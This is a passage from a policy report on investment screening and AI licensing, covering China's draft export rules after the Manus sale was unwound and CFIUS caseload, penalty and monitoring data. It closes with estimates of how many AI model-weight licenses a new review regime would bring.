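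Under the Chinese draft, a developer that only sells hosted access has no license to apply for, however capable its model is. The draft is much more lenient on this point than the June order on Anthropic's models. A foreign laboratory could still distill a Chinese model by training on its answers. The ministry's assurance covers only restricted models, so it is unclear whether a developer could sell foreigners access to a model in the prohibited class.

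The draft complicates the advice that lawyers gave after the Manus decision. In May, Morgan Lewis suggested that licensing technology would attract less attention than buying a Chinese AI company, and Zhong Lun told Chinese companies that they could license abroad if they kept control of their key technology. Under the draft, which came five months later, such a license would have to be registered if it involved a listed technology. Ordinary medicine deals would get easier terms, since a Chinese drug company could get an automatic license to license one of the listed biotechnologies abroad if it kept ownership. Beijing thus proposed automatic licenses for some contracts of a kind that the White House had considered restricting in 2025.

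### Whether founders can leave

The Chinese government undid the sale even though Manus had moved its headquarters, most of its staff and its business out of China. Its power to do so was probably more practical than legal. The founders were in Beijing when the order came, and Meta earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers. Morgan Lewis argues that Beijing's power over a relocated company depends on such remaining ties. A founder with no family or assets in China who sold to a company with no Chinese business would have much less to fear from an NDRC decision.

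The NDRC did not say how much of a company's history has to be Chinese before it will block a sale, and one case does not show where the limit is. An engineer who starts a company in Singapore after five years at Alibaba therefore cannot tell whether its sale would be blocked. This uncertainty may deter some sales. It may also persuade founders to leave China before they build anything, in which case China would lose the research as well as the company.

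Beijing has since made it harder for companies to leave China. New State Council rules on outbound investment took effect on July 1. According to 南风窗, they control how companies move, while the export catalogue defines what they may not take. If a company with an agent like Manus tried the same route today, it would have to register the transfer of any listed technology to its Singapore company. The government could then object before the founders moved, when there would be nothing to unwind.

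### When both governments claim the same company

Washington had helped push Manus out of China. Since January 2025, the outbound investment rule has made American investors wary of Chinese AI companies. According to Morgan Lewis, they ask startups to close their Chinese offices, move key people and stop serving Chinese customers, and some contracts require the company to buy back its shares if regulators object. Each step makes the investment safer under American law but looks to Beijing like a plan to take Chinese technology out of the country.

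Morgan Lewis also expects the two governments' claims to strengthen each other. By undoing the Meta deal, China showed that it still had power over a company that had left, and American officials could cite this as evidence that the company was still Chinese. The argument is better as a prediction about officials than as law, because the American rule depends on where a company does its main business and who owns or controls it, and a foreign government's success in blocking a sale establishes neither.

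No court or treaty body decides between such claims. In 2001 American authorities were willing to let General Electric buy Honeywell with limited changes, but the European Commission prohibited the merger. The analysis in Chambers uses that case to show that one refusal is enough to end a worldwide deal. The companies could abandon the merger with nothing to undo because European approval was a condition of closing. Meta closed its purchase of Manus before China blocked it, and had to sell the company back after four months of integration.

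Manus could also lose access to private American investment. If Tencent's stake amounts to control, the outbound rule treats Manus as Chinese wherever it is headquartered, and Treasury's October proposal would ban Americans from making such investments.

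## What investment screening has achieved and what it costs

CFIUS must report to Congress every year, while China published a single line about its decision on Manus. The CFIUS record is therefore the best evidence of what investment review achieves and what it costs. It also helps estimate how much work reviewing AI licenses would add.

### CFIUS's caseload in 2025

CFIUS received 347 filings in 2025, including 207 full notices and 140 declarations, according to the annual report it released in August 2026. The committee cleared 67 percent of all cases in the first stage. It opened a longer investigation into 114 of the notices, or 55 percent. Cases that closed during an investigation took a median of 91 days from the start of the review.

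Companies withdrew 61 notices and refiled 51 of them, usually to get more time to consider conditions CFIUS had proposed. They abandoned the other ten deals, three for commercial reasons and seven because CFIUS saw no way to reduce the security risk or because they rejected its terms. The President blocked two more, so security concerns visibly stopped nine deals in a year. CFIUS cleared 15 notices with a mitigation agreement and used conditions of some kind in 25 cases, about 12 percent of notices.

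Presidents issued no decisions on cases from 2021 through 2023. Kirkland & Ellis reports four in 2024 and 2025 combined, and a rise in deals that companies abandoned on security grounds. Outcomes have become somewhat harsher, while the number of filings has stayed fairly steady.

The report does not show how many of these deals involved AI because it sorts American companies by industry code, and none of the codes is for AI. Software publishers and computer systems designers each accounted for 20 notices in 2025. AI developers may be among them, but CFIUS has to keep individual cases confidential.

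### The flood predicted in 2018

At the Senate hearing in January 2018, Christopher Padilla of IBM warned of thousands of extra cases, and the economist Gary Hufbauer expected more than 1,000 in total. The actual number of cases was much lower, even after the new law took full effect in February 2020.

| Year | Full notices | Declarations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 172 | None | 172 |
| 2017 | 237 | None | 237 |
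| 2018 | 229 | 20 | 249 |
| 2020 | 187 | 126 | 313 |
| 2022 | 286 | 154 | 440 |
| 2024 | 209 | 116 | 325 |
| 2025 | 207 | 140 | 347 |

Even 2022, the busiest year, had fewer than twice as many filings as 2017. The totals also overstate the number of deals, because a withdrawn notice counts again when the parties refile it, and some declarations lead to a notice for the same deal.

These figures do not show that Padilla was wrong about licenses, because he and Hufbauer were discussing a bill that would have sent technology contracts to CFIUS, and Congress removed that clause. Lawmakers also narrowed the part about small investments. In *Foreign Investment Bill and its Impact on the VC and Startup Ecosystem*, the venture capital trade association NVCA credits the final law with going a long way to protect passive investors, who might otherwise have had to make many filings.

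The numbers show that Congress can extend review to a new kind of deal without overwhelming the committee if it exempts most of the harmless ones and offers a short form for the rest. That approach suited small equity stakes because it is clear whether an investor gets a board seat or technical information. Congress would need an equally clear line for AI licenses.

### What a review costs the parties

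CFIUS charges nothing for a declaration, but its fee for a notice depends on the value of the deal. The fee is $75,000 for a deal worth between $50 million and $250 million, and it reaches its maximum of $300,000 at $750 million. Companies also pay legal fees. A scale like this would be awkward to apply to licenses, because royalties depend on future sales and a company that downloads an open-weight model may pay nothing.

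Delay often costs companies more than the filing fee. Legal deadlines for reviews pause when Congress fails to fund the government, and three funding lapses between October 2025 and April 2026 paused them for more than 120 days in total. CFIUS leaves those days out of its average review times. A company that waited through all three lapses could have spent about eight months in review, twice the normal legal maximum. Unlike a steel mill, a license to a leading AI model may lose much of its value in that time.

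### Who checks the agreements

CFIUS has to make sure that companies keep the promises they made in mitigation agreements. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found about five active agreements at the end of 2000 and almost 230 at the end of 2022 (*Foreign Investment in the U.S.*, 2024). Most have no end date, so they accumulate.

GAO read 19 of the agreements closely. Seventeen required the company to hire people the government had approved, such as a security officer, 16 gave officials a right to inspect, and eight made the company pay for an outside auditor or monitor. These terms would suit a license of model weights fairly well. An inspector could check who can log in to the servers and whether anyone has copied the weights.

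GAO was more doubtful about how CFIUS responds when a company breaks its promises. All the member agencies must agree before CFIUS imposes a fine, and in 2024 the committee had no written procedure for reaching consensus. Officials told GAO that this delayed enforcement and used up staff time. By mid-2025, GAO considered three of its five recommendations complete, including a new practice of reviewing every two years whether each agreement is still necessary, but the enforcement procedure was still a draft. In August 2025, a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025) asked GAO to examine whether monitoring works and whether the agencies have enough staff and authority to do it.

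Officials made 43 site visits in 2023 and 79 in 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). In 2025 they made 40, while the number of agreements they monitored fell only from 242 to 234, as Pillsbury notes. At that rate, an average agreement would get one visit about every six years. Some agreements need few visits; for example, a company that has promised to keep supplying the Pentagon can prove it with delivery records. But an agreement to guard model weights would need frequent visits.

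Staffing probably explains part of the fall. Paul Rosen, who ran investment security at Treasury under President Biden, said the department had nearly doubled its team over several years (MLex, 2026). The committee's report on 2025 describes "considerable staffing shortages" at its member agencies.

### Fines and court orders

CFIUS announced only two penalties in its first five decades, for $1 million and $750,000, and then four in 2023, according to Export Compliance Daily's *CFIUS Issued Record-Setting 4 Penalties Last Year, Opened Other Probes* (2024). Four more companies paid penalties in 2024 for breaking mitigation agreements.

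CFIUS announced the largest fine, $60 million, in August 2024 against the phone company T-Mobile, whose biggest shareholder is Germany's Deutsche Telekom. T-Mobile had signed a mitigation agreement in 2018 to buy its rival Sprint. In 2020 and 2021 it failed to prevent unauthorized access to some sensitive data and was slow to report some of the incidents. Later in 2024, Treasury raised the standard maximum penalty from $250,000 to $5 million per violation, with higher limits for larger deals.

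The case shows that CFIUS will punish a large company from an allied country, but it announced the fine about three years after the breach. A fine that late can do little except make other companies more careful.

The report on 2025 mentions no fines, but it records two findings that companies had skipped a mandatory filing. Pillsbury cautions that this does not prove none were imposed. Presidential orders can also face resistance or delay, and in February 2026 a divestment order ended up in court.

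### Fewer startups with funding

Economists have tried to measure how screening affects companies that never come before CFIUS. The most relevant work is Fiona Paine's study of the 2018 law, which *Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?* (Paine, Townsend and Xu, 2025) summarizes along with other research.

At first, the law's mandatory filing rule applied to companies with critical technologies in 27 industries, including biotechnology and semiconductors. Paine compared startups in the affected industries with those in other industries, before and after the change. Chinese venture firms funded about 39 percent fewer American startups in the affected industries, relative to the others. The total number of startups in the affected industries that received venture funding also fell, by 10 percent.

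The second result is surprising, because Chinese investors had taken part in only about 10 percent of funding rounds. If 39 percent of those rounds had disappeared, the total would have fallen by about 4 percent. Paine explains the result by noting that venture investors work in groups. American firms that had often invested alongside Chinese ones cut their funding of American startups by about 29 percent relative to their investments abroad. Some had relied on their Chinese partners to help them enter the Chinese market.

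The pandemic makes the result less certain, because it began as the law was taking full effect. Comparing industries removes the effects they all shared, but biotechnology had its own boom and slump in those years. The working paper *Shielding or Stifling?* (He, Huang and Jia, 2025) avoids this problem by using news reports of deals that CFIUS stopped between 2008 and 2017, including deals the parties withdrew under pressure. It compares young American technology firms in the sectors of those deals with firms in sectors where CFIUS had not yet stopped a deal.

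After the first such report in a sector, its firms produced about 18 percent fewer patents, and the effect lasted about three years. The drop was about 26 percent in the fields where a firm had been strongest. Firms moved some of their research into less familiar fields, where the quality of their patents did not immediately improve. Firms probably responded this way because many founders hope to sell to a large company, and a blocked deal leads them to expect fewer foreign buyers.

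The study assumes that the news came as a surprise and that the sectors would otherwise have developed alike. But CFIUS tends to intervene where foreign interest is growing and the technology is changing quickly, and those conditions could also affect patents. The 18 percent figure is therefore better evidence that blocking deals does harm than of how much harm it does.

The evidence on takeover prices is thinner. *National Security Policies and Corporate Investment* argues that CFIUS denials deter foreign takeovers of similar companies and reduce those companies' share values. Lower share values suggest that investors expect fewer or lower bids, but do not directly measure the premium a foreign buyer would have paid.

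These studies suggest that reviewing AI licenses could hurt startups more than large developers. A startup without enough computing power to serve customers may depend on licensing its model to bigger companies. If foreign licensees become harder to sign, its investors may offer less money, even if CFIUS never reviews its contracts.

### Whether less technology went abroad

Foreign investors seem to learn from the startups they fund. Paine and colleagues describe a 2024 study by the economist Ufuk Akcigit and others of foreign companies' investments in American startups from 1976 to 2015. After an investment, companies in the investor's home country took out more patents in the startup's field, and the investor itself became more likely to cite the startup's patents. The effect was two to three times as large for Chinese investors as for the average investor. Although these increases came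 after the investments, some of the learning could have happened without them, because patents are public.

Paine's study contains the best evidence that the 2018 law reduced such learning. She looked at American and Chinese biotech startups working on similar treatments that shared a Chinese investor. Before the law, they tended to advance together. Afterward, the link weakened and the Chinese startups fell further behind. That is what the law's supporters would expect if Chinese investors had been passing along what they learned in American boardrooms.

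The same study suggests that some technology moved into contracts instead. American biotech startups that had raised Chinese money became more likely to suspend drug projects or license them to other companies, especially when the Chinese investor had led the funding round. The summary does not report how many licensees were foreign, so it does not prove that China licensed technology it could no longer get by investing. But it does show that licensing can become more common when equity is harder to sell, and CFIUS cannot review licenses.

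Restrictions can also push companies in the targeted country to do their own research. In 2007 the United States tightened controls on exports to China for military use. A study found that the affected Chinese companies imported less of the controlled equipment but became more likely to invest in research and to hold patents.

### Why success is hard to measure

The published cost of screening will always look more solid than the benefit, since economists can count the startups that lost funding but not the weapons a rival failed to build because CFIUS stopped a sale. Deals that buyers never propose because they expect a refusal also leave no record.

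The government has more information than it publishes. The law requires CFIUS to assess whether foreign countries have a coordinated strategy to buy critical American technology. For 2025, the committee said it could not give a meaningful public summary of that assessment. Members of Congress can get classified briefings on some cases, but companies and voters can't judge the claims for themselves.

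In 2025, CFIUS identified thousands of deals that might have been within its powers but that nobody had notified. It looked into 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked the parties to file in nine. The small number of filing requests could mean that few risky deals escape notice, or that the committee lacks the staff to find more of them.

Akcigit and his colleagues tried to get around the problem with a model that assigns a monetary cost to the security risk. In the model, higher barriers to investment could be worthwhile if what foreign investors learn costs American security the equivalent of 2.3 percent of national income, or around $700 billion a year today. The 2.3 percent figure is based on past spending on nuclear deterrence. If the cost is much smaller, lower barriers are better. The result depends almost entirely on the size of this cost, which nobody can observe.

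Assessing one technology may be more useful than producing an estimate for the whole economy. For a model's weights, officials could ask whether the recipient could train an equally good model, how long that would take, and what the weights would let it do in the meantime. Those questions are difficult, but people with technical knowledge can debate the answers.

### US Steel and the limits of national security

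Critics also worry that officials use security review for other purposes. Their leading example is the Japanese company Nippon Steel's deal to buy US Steel for $14.9 billion, announced in December 2023. Politicians of both parties opposed it during an election year. US Steel has its headquarters in Pennsylvania, which was a battleground state. President Biden blocked the deal in January 2025, although Japan is a close military ally.

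President Trump ordered a new review and approved the deal that June, after the companies signed a national security agreement. They promised to invest about $11 billion in the United States by 2028 and gave the government a "golden share". This share lets the President veto moving the company's headquarters out of Pittsburgh, changing its name, sending jobs abroad or closing certain plants. In September 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had threatened a veto to keep an Illinois mill processing steel.

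The law professors Kristen Eichensehr and Cathy Hwang named this broader trend in their 2023 article, *National Security Creep in Corporate Transactions*. They argue that governments have been making security claims about more and more private deals, and that courts, which usually defer to such claims, may be badly placed to check them. Paine and colleagues add that the secrecy encourages lobbying. An industry that wants protection from foreign competitors has an incentive to describe itself as essential to security, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it is.

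Defenders can point to the statute, under which CFIUS is to consider whether American industry can produce what the military needs and whether the country will have enough critical materials. Steel fits both factors, and keeping mills open is a reasonable security condition even when the buyer is Japanese. Some evidence also suggests that CFIUS generally concentrates on sensitive technology. *Technology Diffusion and National Security-Based Restrictions on Inward FDI*, based on 1,054 CFIUS reviews, finds that American companies controlling key technologies were about 81 percent more likely to face intervention than companies that did not innovate.

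The defense justifies the production guarantees but not the conditions on the company's name and headquarters location, which have no obvious connection to military supply. US Steel is one deal among the 2,263 notices that CFIUS handled in a decade, and most reviews attract no political attention. But AI deals do, so US Steel may be a better guide than an average case to how officials would handle a major AI license.

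An official who can block an AI license could ask for a data center in a particular state, a discount for the government or a change in how the model answers political questions. Abu Dhabi had to offer investment in American data centers alongside its promises about chip security. A law on licenses could limit such bargaining by requiring every condition to address a risk that the license creates and requiring officials to publish a summary of the conditions.

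### Faster reviews for known investors

The current administration is trying to make review easier for friendly investors and harder for Chinese ones. In its America First Investment Policy of February 2025, it told CFIUS to create a fast track for investors from allied and partner countries. Treasury began piloting the Known Investor Program that year. Foreign investors in the program give CFIUS detailed information about themselves in advance, so officials do not have to collect it all again for each deal.

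The Treasury Department's *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026), published in February, asked for public comments. According to Mondaq (2026), Treasury also asked how to improve mitigation, monitoring and the search for deals that had not been reported to CFIUS. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the program was moving toward formal rules by late August, and expects investors with good compliance records and favorable nationalities to benefit most.

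President Trump's policy also aims to end the use of open-ended mitigation agreements for investments from adversary countries. The share of notices that CFIUS cleared with conditions was already falling before he returned to office, from about 14 percent in 2022 to 8 percent in 2024, according to Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026).

The fast track could save a lot of work. Investors from Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada filed notices for more separate deals in 2025 than investors from any other country. A similar program for licenses might let a Japanese cloud company show once that its data centers are secure and then license several models without a full review each time.

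Knowing who the buyer is isn't enough. T-Mobile's owner came from a friendly country, but the company still failed to protect sensitive data. The Emirates are a harder case because G42 was a favored partner of Washington but also had a long history of Chinese ties. A fast track for licenses would need regular checks on both the security of the data centers and the companies that own them.

### How many AI licenses CFIUS might have to review

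Nobody publishes a count of AI licensing deals, so any forecast depends on assumptions. The estimates below use two possible triggers (rules about which contracts companies must file).

The narrow trigger applies when an American developer gives a foreign company a copy of unpublished weights from a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. If eight American developers have such models and each signs two to ten of these contracts a year, the trigger would cover 16 to 80 contracts a year. Most of the developers' foreign business would still be hosted access, which the trigger leaves out.

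The broad trigger applies to any business contract between an American and a foreign company for an AI model, a product built on one, or training data. About 20,000 American companies have at least 500 employees. If half of them sign one such contract a year with a foreign supplier, that makes 10,000 contracts. If another 1,000 American companies sell AI products and each gains 20 foreign business customers a year, that adds 20,000. The total of 30,000 a year leaves out small buyers and free downloads. Exempting allies and ordinary customers might remove nine in ten of these, leaving 3,000.

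About a quarter of CFIUS notices in 2025 led to a second filing for the same deal. If licenses followed the same pattern, there would be about a quarter more filings than contracts.

| | Narrow trigger | Broad trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts a year | 16 to 80 | 30,000 |
| After exemptions | 16 to 80 | 3,000 |
| Filings, with repeats | 20 to 100 | 3,750 |
| Compared with 347 filings in 2025 | 6 to 29 percent more | Nearly 11 times as many more |

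If each of the 33 packages in the Commerce Department's AI exports program led to one or two model-weight licenses a year, the total would be 33 to 66 a year, roughly in line with the narrow estimate.

Monitoring would add to the workload. Almost any license of powerful weights would need security conditions. If half of the narrow group ended in a mitigation agreement, there would be 8 to 40 new agreements a year. The Defense Department aims to give each officer about 15, so that would be enough work for one to three more officers at each agency that monitors them. Under the broad trigger, even if only 7 percent of filings ended in an agreement, as in 2025, CFIUS would add about 260 a year, more than the 234 it monitors now.

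These assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of three. The narrow trigger would then produce at most 300 filings, still fewer than CFIUS received in 2025. The broad trigger, even with generous exemptions, would produce at least 1,250 filings if the estimate is too high and more than 10,000 if it is too low. Padilla's forecast of thousands or tens of thousands of cases was therefore plausible for a broadly worded law, but not for one limited to the weights of the most capable models.

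Some companies would also avoid review by selling hosted access instead of weights, and others by licensing models just below the computing threshold. CFIUS would have trouble finding unreported contracts because the commercial databases it searches for them mostly track investments and acquisitions. A narrow rule would produce a small caseload partly because it would be fairly easy to avoid.
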